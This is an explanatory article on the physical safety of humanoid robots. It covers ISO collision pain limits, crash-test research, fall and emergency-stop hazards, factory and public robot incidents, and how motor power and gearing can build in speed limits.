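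For a blow to the chest, the force limit is 280 newtons (twice 140). The chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre, and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the combined mass term, m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H), is 400 / 50 = 8 kg. The speed limit is then 280 / √(25,000 × 8), or about 0.63 m/s.

At 5 mph (2.24 m/s), the same robot would strike the chest with a force of about 1,000 newtons (447 × 2.24). That is more than three and a half times the pain limit and, if the threefold rule held for the chest, somewhat above the level at which injury would begin. The robot might therefore bruise someone who did not see it coming, even at a speed any jogger could outrun.

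The table shows the same calculation for other body parts. If a body part is trapped against a wall or tabletop, it can't recoil, which has the same effect as making m_H infinite. The formula then becomes v_max = F_max / √(k × m_R), with F_max set by the lower limit for sustained pressure.

| Body part | Pain limit, free / trapped | Highest speed, free | Force at 5 mph, free | Highest speed, trapped |
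|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N / 140 N | 0.63 m/s | 1,000 N | 0.28 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N / 110 N | 0.78 m/s | 630 N | 0.35 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N / 140 N | 1.36 m/s | 460 N | 0.16 m/s |
| Face | 65 N / 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 1,070 N | 0.08 m/s |

A free hand tolerates the fastest impact because it is light and moves away when struck, but a trapped hand tolerates only about an eighth of that speed. In this example, even the slow factory speed of 250 mm/s is too fast for a trapped hand, and for a face whether trapped or free.

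The speeds in the table are also lower than most of those in the chase calculations. A robot that kept to 0.63 m/s could bump into people's chests without hurting them. It would also be slower than the frail walker at 0.8 m/s, so nearly everyone who can walk could outpace it.

Making the robot lighter helps only to a limited extent. To hit a chest at 5 mph within the limit, the robot would need an effective mass of about 640 grams, far less than that of a whole humanoid. The standard defines a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. This rule suits an arm on a fixed base, but if it applied to a walking 57 kg Tesla Bot with empty hands, the effective mass would be 28.5 kg. That would lower the speed limit for the chest to 0.43 m/s and raise the force at 5 mph to about 1,400 newtons.

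Padding reduces the force of a collision by making the contact softer. To keep the robot with an effective mass of 10 kg within the chest limit at 5 mph, the padding would have to compress by about 13 centimetres. That is more than a soft fabric suit provides, though thinner padding would still reduce the force and spread it over a larger area.

### What happened in crash tests

Pain limits show only where discomfort starts. To find out how badly a robot could hurt someone, Sami Haddadin and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran tests with the equipment that carmakers use. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests at the German Automobile Club's test centre in which a 14 kg robot arm, with an effective mass of about 4 kg, struck a crash-test dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s.

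Researchers assessed a robot arm's blows to the head partly with the Head Injury Criterion, which carmakers calculate from how sharply the head accelerates and for how long. All the scores for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the band that European car-safety ratings colour green. The team then let the arm strike a volunteer at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s on the head. The volunteer was not injured.

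If the arm's effective mass was again about 4 kg, the spring formula implies that it struck the chest with roughly 800 newtons, nearly three times the pain limit, and the head with about six times the pain limit for the forehead. A result from one volunteer cannot establish that such blows are safe for everybody, but it supports the view that the limits leave a wide margin before injury.

To find out how much a robot's mass matters, the team ran industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg into a replica of the dummy's head. At speeds up to 2 m/s, they put the chance of a serious head injury at no more than about 0.15%. At higher speeds, the largest robot scored as follows:

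| Speed of the 2,350 kg robot | Head Injury Criterion | Estimated chance of serious head injury |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m/s | 135 | 1.2% |
| 3.7 m/s | 246 | 3.6% |

These chances are surprisingly low for a machine heavier than most cars. However, the Head Injury Criterion was developed to separate life-threatening injuries from lesser ones, such as a broken cheekbone. The forces in the tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face, so the team simulated fractures. A speed of 0.5 to 1 m/s was enough for a heavy robot to break every facial and skull bone they modelled except the forehead, which withstood impacts up to about 2 m/s. At 2 m/s, even a light robot was likely to break the upper jaw.

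The simulations used the stiffest bones in the literature, and the team estimated that this overstated the danger by a factor of about two. In other researchers' experiments on cadaver heads, fractures were unusual below 50 joules, and a head hitting a hard surface at 2 m/s has only about 10 joules of energy. Still, a robot moving at 5 mph could realistically break bones in a person's face.

The bone simulations also suggest that the estimate of 1,070 newtons on the face at 5 mph may be too low. The ISO standard's spring constants describe flesh under loads that just begin to hurt. In a harder blow, the flesh flattens and the robot presses against bone, which is much stiffer. For a forehead hitting an immovable object at 2 m/s, the ISO spring constant gives about 1,600 newtons, while Haddadin and colleagues' worst-case stiffness gives 4,400.

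Their results also show why a robot can't rely on detecting a collision and pulling back. When the arm hit the dummy's head, the peak force was over within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the arm's joints had begun to rise. The team tried several automatic reactions, including one triggered by an almost instant signal from the impact itself, but none reduced the injury scores because the motors could not remove the energy in time. A speed limit therefore has to be in force before the robot touches anyone. A soft covering helped because it acts during the impact without having to detect anything.

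### Why heavy robots are worse when they trap someone

A 2,350 kg robot was hardly more dangerous to the dummy's head than one a tenth of its weight, because a head that is free to move gets pushed away. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, the head quickly reaches the robot's speed and the flesh stops compressing. Haddadin and colleagues compare this to a person running into a wall, where making the wall thicker doesn't make the collision any worse.

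In the spring formula, the combined mass can never exceed the mass of the lighter body. As the robot gets heavier, the peak force therefore approaches v × √(k × m_H), which does not depend on the robot's mass. In a collision with a human head, a robot with an effective mass of about 17 kg produces 90% of this maximum force.

A trapped head can't move away, so its flesh and bone absorb all the energy of the robot's movement. The force is then v × √(k × m_R), which keeps growing with the robot's mass. The next table applies both formulas to a face struck at 1 m/s, using the effective masses of the four robots in the crash tests.

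| Effective mass of robot | Force on a free face | Force on a trapped face |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 400 N | 550 N |
| 12 kg | 490 N | 950 N |
| 67 kg | 560 N | 2,200 N |
| 1,870 kg | 570 N | 11,800 N |

The spring model doesn't apply to the highest figures, because the bone would have broken first. But the pattern agrees with Haddadin and colleagues' simulations of a trapped upper jaw, in which the robot's mass had a very large effect even though each robot braked as hard as it could.

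The danger depends on speed and motor strength as well as mass. In a free collision, the blow is over before the motors have much effect, so low speed protects people far more than weak motors do. Weak motors help mainly when a robot traps someone, because the motors can keep pushing after the arm has stopped moving. The arm of Unitree's H1-2, for example, can push with about 200 newtons at the wrist, so it could press a hand against a table with a force well above the pain limit of 140 newtons.

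A robot with weak motors can still push hard if its arm is almost straight. Haddadin and colleagues found that even a light arm can exert very large forces in this position, for the same reason that people lock their elbows to push a stalled car. The push from the hand is the torque at the elbow divided by the elbow's distance from the straight line between the shoulder and the hand. If that distance is 2 centimetres, a torque of only 20 newton-metres produces 1,000 newtons, as long as the rest of the robot can brace against it. To limit the force at the hand, a designer has to keep the arm out of such positions near people, as well as choose small motors.

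Haddadin and colleagues cite a 2004 report by the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, in which most injuries from robots involved a trapped body part. Homes also have many places where a robot could trap someone, such as the gap between the robot and a kitchen counter.

The standard may underestimate this danger. It lowers the force limit for sustained pressure but, as Zanella and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the mass of the body part, so the formula still treats a trapped hand as though it could recoil. For the robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.68 m/s for a hand, but the limit for a hand that cannot move should be 0.16 m/s. At 0.68 m/s, the trapped hand would receive about 590 newtons, more than four times the force limit. The error is much smaller for the chest, which is too heavy to recoil far even when it is free to move.

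### Objections to the limits

The people in the pain studies are a poor match for the people in a home. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men. Lucas and colleagues, who tested 11 men aged 23 to 58, note that older people feel pain at lower forces. None of these studies included children, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve a study that struck children until they felt pain.

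Height makes this gap worse. An arm moving at the height of an adult's abdomen may be level with a small child's face. In the example above, the limit is 0.78 m/s for the abdomen but only 0.14 m/s for the face. The face figure comes from adults. A robot moving at the limit for a parent's abdomen would have to slow to less than a fifth of that speed to be safe for a toddler's face.

The limits are based on pain, which plausibly gives most adults some margin before injury, even if they are more fragile than the volunteers. For a frail person whose bones break easily, the force that hurts and the force that injures may be much closer together, and Park and colleagues only assumed that pain comes first. ISO acknowledged in its 2016 document that the data were limited and said it would revise the numbers as better studies appeared.

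The studies also disagree. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han and colleagues, 2024) measured the pain of impacts in 37 people and found that results varied considerably between studies because each used different contact conditions. Zanella and colleagues argue that doubling the contact area should double the permitted speed, since it halves the pressure. But Lucas and colleagues found that a larger area did not always raise the pain threshold. At a point on the upper arm near the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with a block 7 mm square, 64 newtons with one 14 mm square, and only 32 newtons with one 24 mm square. They suspect that the largest block loads deeper tissue, but they have not confirmed this, and the result needs repeating because they tested only 11 volunteers. Until then, designers should be wary of assuming that a broader surface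 always permits a faster robot.

The rule for estimating a robot's effective mass, half the moving mass plus the load, is also disputed. It is easy to calculate but ignores the arm's position and direction of motion. An arm that swings sideways from a bent elbow puts less mass behind a blow than one that thrusts forward along its own length. Zanella and colleagues report experiments showing that the rule is often too cautious, which slows the robot for no benefit. In some positions, however, the effective mass is higher than the rule suggests, so the robot could exceed the pain limit while obeying its speed limit. A computer can instead calculate the effective mass for each position and direction, but this requires an accurate model of the robot and the location of the contact.

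Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi go further and propose a controller that makes an arm behave as if it were lighter, so that it can move faster under the same rule. In their simulations, the arm moved faster and stayed within the limits. Haddadin and colleagues' crash tests give some reason for doubt, at least for blows to the head. The controller can make the arm seem lighter only by adjusting its motors, and in the tests, the peak force of a hard impact had passed before the motors could respond. The method seems more promising for softer body parts, where the contact lasts longer.

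Haddadin and colleagues, by contrast, considered the rules far too strict. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 limited a robot working beside people to 0.25 m/s, 80 watts of power or 150 newtons of force. Haddadin's group thought these limits could be more than ten times higher without causing broken bones. Everyday accidents offer some support for this view. By the standard's own formula, a person who walks into a lamp post at 1.3 m/s hits their face with more than eleven times the permitted force, and most people recover without treatment.

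But the comparison holds only if it is acceptable for robots to hurt people as often as lamp posts do. A factory worker or a grandmother who shares a room with a robot all day could be bumped many times, and would reasonably expect it not to hurt. Limits based on pain therefore suit routine contact, while limits based on fractures are more relevant to a rare malfunction and to Musk's question of whether people would be safe if something went wrong. At 5 mph, a robot would exceed the pain limit for every body part in the table, and it might break bones in the face.

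Some of the caution also comes from not knowing which body part the robot will hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a common research arm, the Franka Emika Panda. Under the standard's mass rule, the arm has to keep to 0.15 m/s if it might hit a face, or 0.10 m/s if the face might be trapped. If it were certain to touch only a chest that was free to recoil, it could average about 1.5 m/s. A robot that reliably recognises people and their surroundings could therefore work more than ten times as fast. Zanella and colleagues add that most factories don't attempt this, because the technology isn't reliable enough and smaller firms prefer something simple and cheap.

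### Keeping strong robots at a distance

Many robots need to be strong or fast, so the standards offer another approach, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot uses cameras or laser scanners to track how far away people are, slows down as they approach, and stops before they can reach it. Its strength then matters much less, so even a robot that could crush a person can operate in the same room as people.

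The method depends on a minimum distance, which the 2025 standard makes a binding part of its text:

S = v_H × (T_R + T_S) + v_R × T_R + B + C + Z

Here v_H is the speed of the person walking towards the robot, v_R is the robot's speed, T_R is the system's reaction time, and T_S is the robot's stopping time. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

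A humanoid walking at 5 mph towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that safety engineers usually assume, needs a minimum distance of about 3.6 metres if the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². A harder stop might make it fall over. The robot travels 0.22 metres before it starts to brake and another 1.25 metres in the 1.12 seconds it takes to stop. Over the full 1.22 seconds, the person walks 1.95 metres. C and Z together add 0.2 metres.

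That distance is easy to provide in a warehouse, but in a five-metre kitchen the robot would have to slow down almost whenever someone came in. At 250 mm/s with the same brakes, the minimum distance falls to about 60 centimetres, so a robot could move quickly in an empty room and slow down only when people are close. Low speed would still provide much of the protection.

The formula doesn't include the robot's strength or mass, though mass has an indirect effect because a heavier robot or load usually takes longer to stop. This is the method's main attraction, but it also means that nothing limits the harm if the sensors miss someone. A child behind a sofa or a person coming round a door may be well inside the minimum distance before any camera sees them. The method also can't prevent a person from running into a stopped robot. And it rules out the tasks for which many people would want a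 strong robot at home, such as helping someone out of a chair, because these require contact while the robot is moving.

Engineers can combine the two methods, so that a robot moves fast when nobody is near, slows as people approach and stays within the pain limits when it might touch them. This is probably a better safeguard against accidents than making the robot permanently slow, as long as the sensors work. It protects people much less from a hijacked robot, because an intruder could use the same sensors to find them.

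## Dangers that remain when a robot is slow and weak

A robot could move slowly enough to meet every pain limit in the ISO table and still fall on someone or scald them with a pan of hot water. The third premise of the argument for slow, weak robots, that a robot's danger comes from its speed and strength, leaves out its weight and whatever it can pick up or switch on.

### The energy in a fall

Suppose a humanoid weighs 80 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m when it falls over. The fall releases about 630 joules (mass × gravity × height = 80 × 9.8 × 0.8). The robot in the earlier example that could bump a chest painlessly had about 2 joules of kinetic energy, with an effective mass of 10 kg and a speed of 0.63 m/s. The fall releases more than 300 times as much energy, and none of it has to come from the motors.

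Much of that energy would go into the floor and the robot's own frame. But just 8% of the fall's energy is 50 joules, the level below which skull fractures were unusual in the cadaver experiments. If a stiff robot 1.7 m tall toppled, its head, the fastest-moving part, would reach about 7 m/s, three times Musk's 5 mph. From a five-degree lean, the robot would take about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. An alert adult could probably step aside in that time, but a toddler or someone leaning on the robot for support could not.

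Limits on speed and torque don't reduce this energy, and they may make falls more likely. A biped that starts to tip has to swing a foot under itself quickly and then push hard, which is hard to do with slow, weak legs. Lower weight does reduce the energy. In a fall from the same height, the 57 kg Tesla Bot would release about 450 joules and the 30 kg NEO about 235. Sprout, which is shorter and lighter still, would release about 110 joules if its centre of mass dropped half a metre.

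### Why an emergency stop can cause the injury

An emergency stop halts a machine's hazardous motion at once, independently of its normal program. On a factory arm, the button cuts the power and brakes hold the arm in place. A walking humanoid is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only by continually balancing itself. Without power, "it can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

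A biped robot can fall when its emergency stop cuts the power. People press the stop when the robot is already too close to someone, so it could fall on that person. A flat battery or a broken cable can also make it fall. Brakes on the joints wouldn't prevent falls, because a light push can tip over a biped with locked joints.

The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, also permits an emergency stop that brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. A humanoid could use those extra seconds to kneel, but it would need working sensors, motors and software, and a fault in one of these may be why someone pressed the button.

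The German company Neura Robotics has tried to make falls less dangerous for people near its 4NE1, a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kg. Neura's founder, David Reger, says that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses straight down onto itself. A vertical collapse releases nearly as much energy as a topple, but it keeps the robot's head and shoulders from swinging out into the room. It would take independent tests to show whether this works as Reger describes, especially with a child at the robot's feet.

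Agility Robotics tries to lower its robot before an accident happens. When its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, detects a person, it moves aside, stands still or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Halving the height of the robot's centre of mass halves the energy available for a fall. Like speed and separation monitoring, this approach works only if the robot notices the person in time, and it rules out tasks that need contact.

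Other makers have given up legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". On a flat floor he is probably right, so an emergency stop can just cut the power. But the robot can't climb ordinary stairs, which many homes have.

### Brooks's three metres

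Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size robot that is walking. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argued that small humanoids give a false impression of the danger, because people who feel safe beside a half-size robot assume that a safe full-size one will soon follow.

Brooks argues that a robot's weight grows much faster than its height. If a designer doubles every length in a robot, its volume and mass rise eightfold (2³), and Brooks estimates that the energy needed to move it in the same way does too. Increasing every length by 50% multiplies the energy by about 3.4. The true increase could be larger, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold when the lengths double. The designer then has to make the legs proportionally thicker, which adds more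 weight.

In a fall, the bigger robot releases 16 times as much energy, rather than eight times, because it has eight times the mass and its centre of mass drops twice as far.

Brooks also objected to how today's humanoids balance. Human tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next. Most humanoids are stiff, and when they stumble, powerful motors pump a lot of energy into the legs. If the robot recovers, its legs push that energy into the ground within a few tenths of a second. If it falls, the legs may swing freely with the energy still in them, and Brooks warned that they could severely injure anyone they hit. A robot that uses its motors to stay upright may therefore be more dangerous than one that goes limp.

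Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, concluded that walking robots would not be certified to work among people until somebody built a much safer kind. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility replied under the essay that motors can now imitate springs and that work had begun on extending the safety standards to humanoids. The commenter added that factories already accept robots in separate work areas, and that two years was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work outside them. Brooks told readers not to expect one soon.

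Even Digit 5, which Agility unveiled a year later, relies on keeping an upright robot away from people.

One weakness of the scaling argument is that a full-size robot doesn't have to be an enlarged copy of a small one. Sprout would weigh about 90 kg if it were scaled up to NEO's height, but NEO weighs 30 kg. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, but that doesn't change the physics of a fall. Three metres seems a reasonable margin for an adult-sized robot, though few kitchens have that much room. The robot could reach about 1.7 m by toppling, and the rest allows for a stumble.

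### What a weak hand can hold

A small force can do serious damage through a sharp object because the force is concentrated on a tiny area. Blue, the deliberately weak arm from Berkeley, can hold 2 kg continuously, which takes about 20 newtons. Pressing that hard with a blunt fingertip of 2 square centimetres would produce a pressure of 0.1 newtons per square millimetre. A knife point of a tenth of a square millimetre would raise the pressure to 200 newtons per square millimetre, two thousand times as much.

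Forensic measurements vary with the blade and the part of the body, but a sharp knife generally goes through skin at a few tens of newtons or less. Low speed doesn't prevent this. An arm with 2 joules of kinetic energy could bump a chest painlessly, but if it held a knife, the same energy would drive the blade nearly 7 centimetres into a body that resisted with a constant 30 newtons, even if the motors stopped pushing at contact.

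The German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight KUKA robot arm holding tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes how researchers drove the tools into artificial skin and lamb tissue, and examined contact with a human arm under controlled conditions. They ran the robot with and without a system that detects contact and stops the arm. Without it, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue.

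Detecting contact may work better here than in the crash tests on dummy heads, where the blow was over before the motors could react. At 0.63 m/s, a blade takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 2 centimetres, several times as long as a hard blow to the head lasts. A fast enough reaction could therefore turn a deep wound into a shallow one, if the system is working and switched on.

A weak grip also offers some protection. If a robot gripped a knife's handle with the 12 newtons that Sprout's makers allow, and the coefficient of friction on each side were 0.5, the handle would slide back through the fingers once the blade met more than about 12 newtons of resistance. But a very sharp point might pierce skin with less force than that. A hand that weak would also drop a full saucepan.

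Other household dangers need even less strength. A kettle holding a litre of water weighs around 2 kg, which is within Blue's continuous rating. Just after boiling, the water holds about 260,000 joules more heat than it would at body temperature, over 400 times the energy of the falling humanoid. Only part of that heat would reach anyone's skin, but pouring the water slowly would not make the scald less severe.

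A robot with one weak finger could switch on an electric hob under a tea towel or lock the only door out of a burning room. It could also harm someone without using force, by giving them the wrong tablets. A weak robot that could sit in a car and reach the controls could drive a 1,500 kg machine, because power steering and power brakes take little enough strength for small and elderly people to use.

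Manufacturers design most household equipment so that people with little strength can use it. Making a robot too weak to misuse a kettle or a door would therefore make it too weak to be much help with them. The Blue team's list of chores includes the dishwasher, which usually has knives in it.

Slowness still helps against some of these dangers. An adult who is awake can step back from a knife approaching at 25 centimetres per second. But slowness doesn't help when a robot hands someone the wrong medicine.

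### The factory record

The best records of people hurt by robots come from factories, where most robots are fast, strong and fixed to the floor. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national register of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved a robot. Machinery caught or compressed the worker in 25 of them (61%), while only five were recorded as a blow from an object. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths.

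In at least 24 cases, a worker was doing maintenance, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These workers had entered the robot's area, which people are normally kept out of, and the robot moved while they were there.

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes early cases that follow the same pattern. In 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford factory in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him to death from behind. In Japan in 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot and accidentally started it. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would have cut the power. In 1984, an American operator who had recently finished a week's robot training crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal, and the back end of the robot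 crushed him.

The true number of deaths is uncertain. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne worked, had earlier counted at least 61 over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to EHS Today. Layne thought his own figure was probably too low. The register had no separate code for robots, so he had to search the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that injury records also contain too little detail about how each incident happened.

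Non-fatal injuries follow a somewhat different pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mostly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The amputations suggest that fingers were trapped rather than struck, because a hand that is free to move recoils from a blow. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with fractures mainly to the legs and feet, so a wheeled base may still run into people even if it can't topple.

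South Korea recorded many more accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in which robots injured their operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. The two countries' figures aren't directly comparable, because the American reports cover only severe injuries.

These records give the premise considerable support, since most of the machines that killed people were powerful. But toddlers are rarely in factories, and almost none of the robots in the records could walk. The low number of falls is therefore weak evidence about the danger of a humanoid falling in a home.

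### Humanoids in public

Most humanoid robot incidents reported in the press happened at performances. In the best-known case, a Unitree G1 kicked a young boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-west China, in June 2026. The boy was not seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, which cited Shanghai Daily. His mother complained that staff were slow to react.

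It is unclear who or what was controlling the robot. The boy's parents said that staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. If so, the kick was partly an operator's mistake, but the robot still had no safeguard to stop its leg when a child came within reach.

Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, put the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons. This is hard to believe, because it is less than half of ISO's 220-newton pain limit for a brief blow to an adult's abdomen. By the spring formula, a leg with an effective mass of 3 kg would strike an abdomen with 100 newtons at just 0.6 m/s, and a spinning kick is much faster. The G1 is among the smaller humanoids, yet its kick left the boy on the ground in pain.

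Lim also reported that a G1's swinging arm injured a child at a festival in Shanxi province in March. NDTV reported that in May, a robot tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang and began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers around it. The robot kept moving after it fell, so people had to keep clear of its legs as well as its falling body.

In a milder incident in California, a humanoid dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reported in March that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (ABC7 News, 2026) also reported that employees blamed human error.

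It took three servers to pull the robot away by a strap on its neck, according to The American Bazaar. The publication identified the robot as apparently an AgiBot X2, a small humanoid, and suggested that the staff might not have known how to use its kill switch. This is one of the few recorded cases of people trying to overpower a humanoid. The servers were presumably trying not to break the robot or knock it into the customers, so the incident is a poor measure of its strength. But it shows that switching a robot off may depend on whether a waiter has had training. Diners in a hot pot restaurant cook in simmering broth at the table, so a flailing arm can also cause burns by spilling the broth, even if it doesn't hit anyone.

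### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most serious claims about a humanoid's strength come from a court case. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

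Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the company's Figure 02 robot produced forces more than twenty times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee, and that on another occasion a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel also says that Figure dropped a safety certification for the emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

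Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his "falsehoods" in court. No court appears to have ruled on his claims.

The claim about force is at least physically plausible. ISO's pain limit for the forehead is 130 newtons, and twenty times that is 2,600 newtons, about the force that broke facial bones in the crash-test research. Figure's newer model walks more slowly than most adults, but its arms could still move quickly. If Gruendel is right, a robot slow enough for nearly anyone to walk away from might still be able to kill someone standing next to it.

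### "No serious injuries" and how little it proves

In mid-2026, makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of none that had killed or seriously hurt anyone. The incidents in China and California are consistent with this. But the makers have an interest in saying so, and they may not hear about every injury after selling a robot.

Humanoids have also had little opportunity to cause serious injuries. They were only beginning to enter workplaces, and Agility's robots at a car-parts factory worked inside a Plexiglas enclosure. A robot kept apart from people can't fall on them, so its working hours are not evidence of whether it would be safe in a home.

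Nobody seems to publish the number of hours people have spent within reach of a moving humanoid. Suppose it is 10 million, which would take 10,000 robots spending 1,000 hours each near people. If no serious injury occurred in that time, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 10 million hours. Morgan Stanley analysts expect a billion humanoids by 2050. If each spent 2,000 hours a year near people, a rate of 3 per 10 million hours would mean 600,000 serious injuries a year. The true rate could be far lower, but 10 million hours without a serious injury would not be enough to show that.

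### Which injuries a limit would have prevented

The table gives a rough judgement on the recorded cases, assuming the limit was working at the time and the robot was otherwise the same.

| Recorded case | Would lower speed have helped? | Would weaker motors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 American deaths in which machinery caught or compressed a worker | sometimes, by giving the worker time to get out | often, if the moving parts were also light |
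| 5 American deaths classed as a blow | probably | only a little |
| Boy kicked in Xinjiang | yes | only by making the kick slower |
| Dancing robot in Cupertino | yes | yes, staff could have held it more easily |

Weaker motors would not have been enough to save Robert Williams. If the transfer vehicle weighed 1,000 kg and trapped his chest at the slow factory speed of 250 mm/s, its momentum alone would have produced about 1,250 newtons, nine times the pain limit for sustained pressure. The vehicle would also have had to be much lighter, and then it could not have carried heavy parts.

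Cutting the power would have prevented many of the factory deaths without making the robots any weaker. Layne recommends shutting the machine down completely before maintenance and locking the switch so that nobody can restart it while someone is inside. This rule is harder to apply to a humanoid, because a technician has to seat it or hang it from a frame before switching it off.

A speed limit would have been the most useful measure in the humanoid incidents. A robot that could move its limbs at no more than 0.6 m/s could not have delivered that kick, but it also could not have performed the martial arts show.

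Low speed and weak motors would do least to prevent injuries from a robot falling on someone or hurting them with a tool. None of the recorded humanoid incidents involved either. A designer can reduce the danger of a fall by making the robot lighter and shorter or putting it on wheels. Knives and boiling water are harder to deal with, because a household robot that can't handle them isn't much use in a kitchen.

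## Whether the limits can be made permanent

A speed limit would have prevented the kick in Xinjiang only if it had been working at the time. The fourth premise of the argument is that nobody can lift the limits, which depends on where in the robot each limit is set. Limits can be set at several levels, from the motor, which can be changed only with new parts, to the robot's learned behaviour, which a download can replace.

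### Motor size and gearing

A motor's power is its torque multiplied by its turning speed (P = τω). Gears can increase one by reducing the other, but they can't add power. Suppose a joint delivers 200 watts to a limb 0.3 m long. If the joint turns at 10 radians per second, or about one and a half turns per second, the end of the limb moves at 3 m/s and pushes with 67 newtons. With five times the gear reduction, it moves at 0.6 m/s and pushes with 333 newtons.

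A designer who changes only the gears therefore gets a robot that is slow or weak, but not both. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) complain in *RAIPAL* that existing humanoid arms tend to be either "strong and slow" or "fast and weak". To make an arm both slow and weak, the designer has to give it less power. Even then, a small motor can build up energy over a long swing. The 2006 factory standard allowed 80 watts, which could put 40 joules into a half-second swing, about twenty times the energy of the painless bump to the chest.

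Top speed also has a physical cap. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, and the motor stops speeding up when the two are equal. Some motor drivers can exceed this speed by weakening the motor's magnetic field, but this reduces torque. At 80 volts, the shoulder joint that Kim and colleagues built reaches at most 12.8 radians per second, which would move a hand 0.3 m from the joint at 3.8 m/s. Halving the voltage would roughly halve both speeds.

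Limits built into a robot's hardware are the hardest to change. Wear doesn't make the robot faster or stronger, and raising the limits requires a different motor, gearbox or battery.

### Why high gearing makes a limb hit harder

Gearing down a fast motor, which seems the simplest way to make a robot slow, also increases the limb's effective mass. The motor's spinning part, the rotor, adds much more to that mass at a high gear ratio.

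With a gear ratio of N:1, the rotor turns N times as fast as the joint. If the joint turns at speed ω and the rotor's inertia (its resistance to changes in spin) is J, the rotor's kinetic energy is

½ × J × (Nω)² = ½ × (N² × J) × ω²

The limb therefore behaves as if it carried an extra inertia of N² × J, which engineers call reflected inertia. One factor of N comes from the rotor's higher speed, and the other comes from energy depending on the square of speed. At a distance r from the joint, the reflected inertia feels like an extra mass of

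m = N² × J / r²

A 100-gram ring with a radius of 3 cm has an inertia of about 0.0001 kg·m². A rotor with that inertia, driving a 0.3 m limb through a 100:1 gear reduction, adds about 11 kg of effective mass at the end of the limb. With a 10:1 reduction, it adds about 0.11 kg.

The shoulder motor in Kim and colleagues' arm has a rotor of nearly this size. Its 22:1 gearbox gives the rotor an effective mass of 0.64 kg at 0.3 m. Limiting the hand to 0.63 m/s by gearing alone would require a ratio of about 134:1. That would increase the rotor's effective mass to 24 kg and, in theory, raise the joint's peak torque from 180 newton-metres to more than 1,000. The arm would be slow, but very dangerous to anyone it trapped. A lower battery voltage would slow the hand without adding any effective mass, so it is the better way to build in a speed limit.

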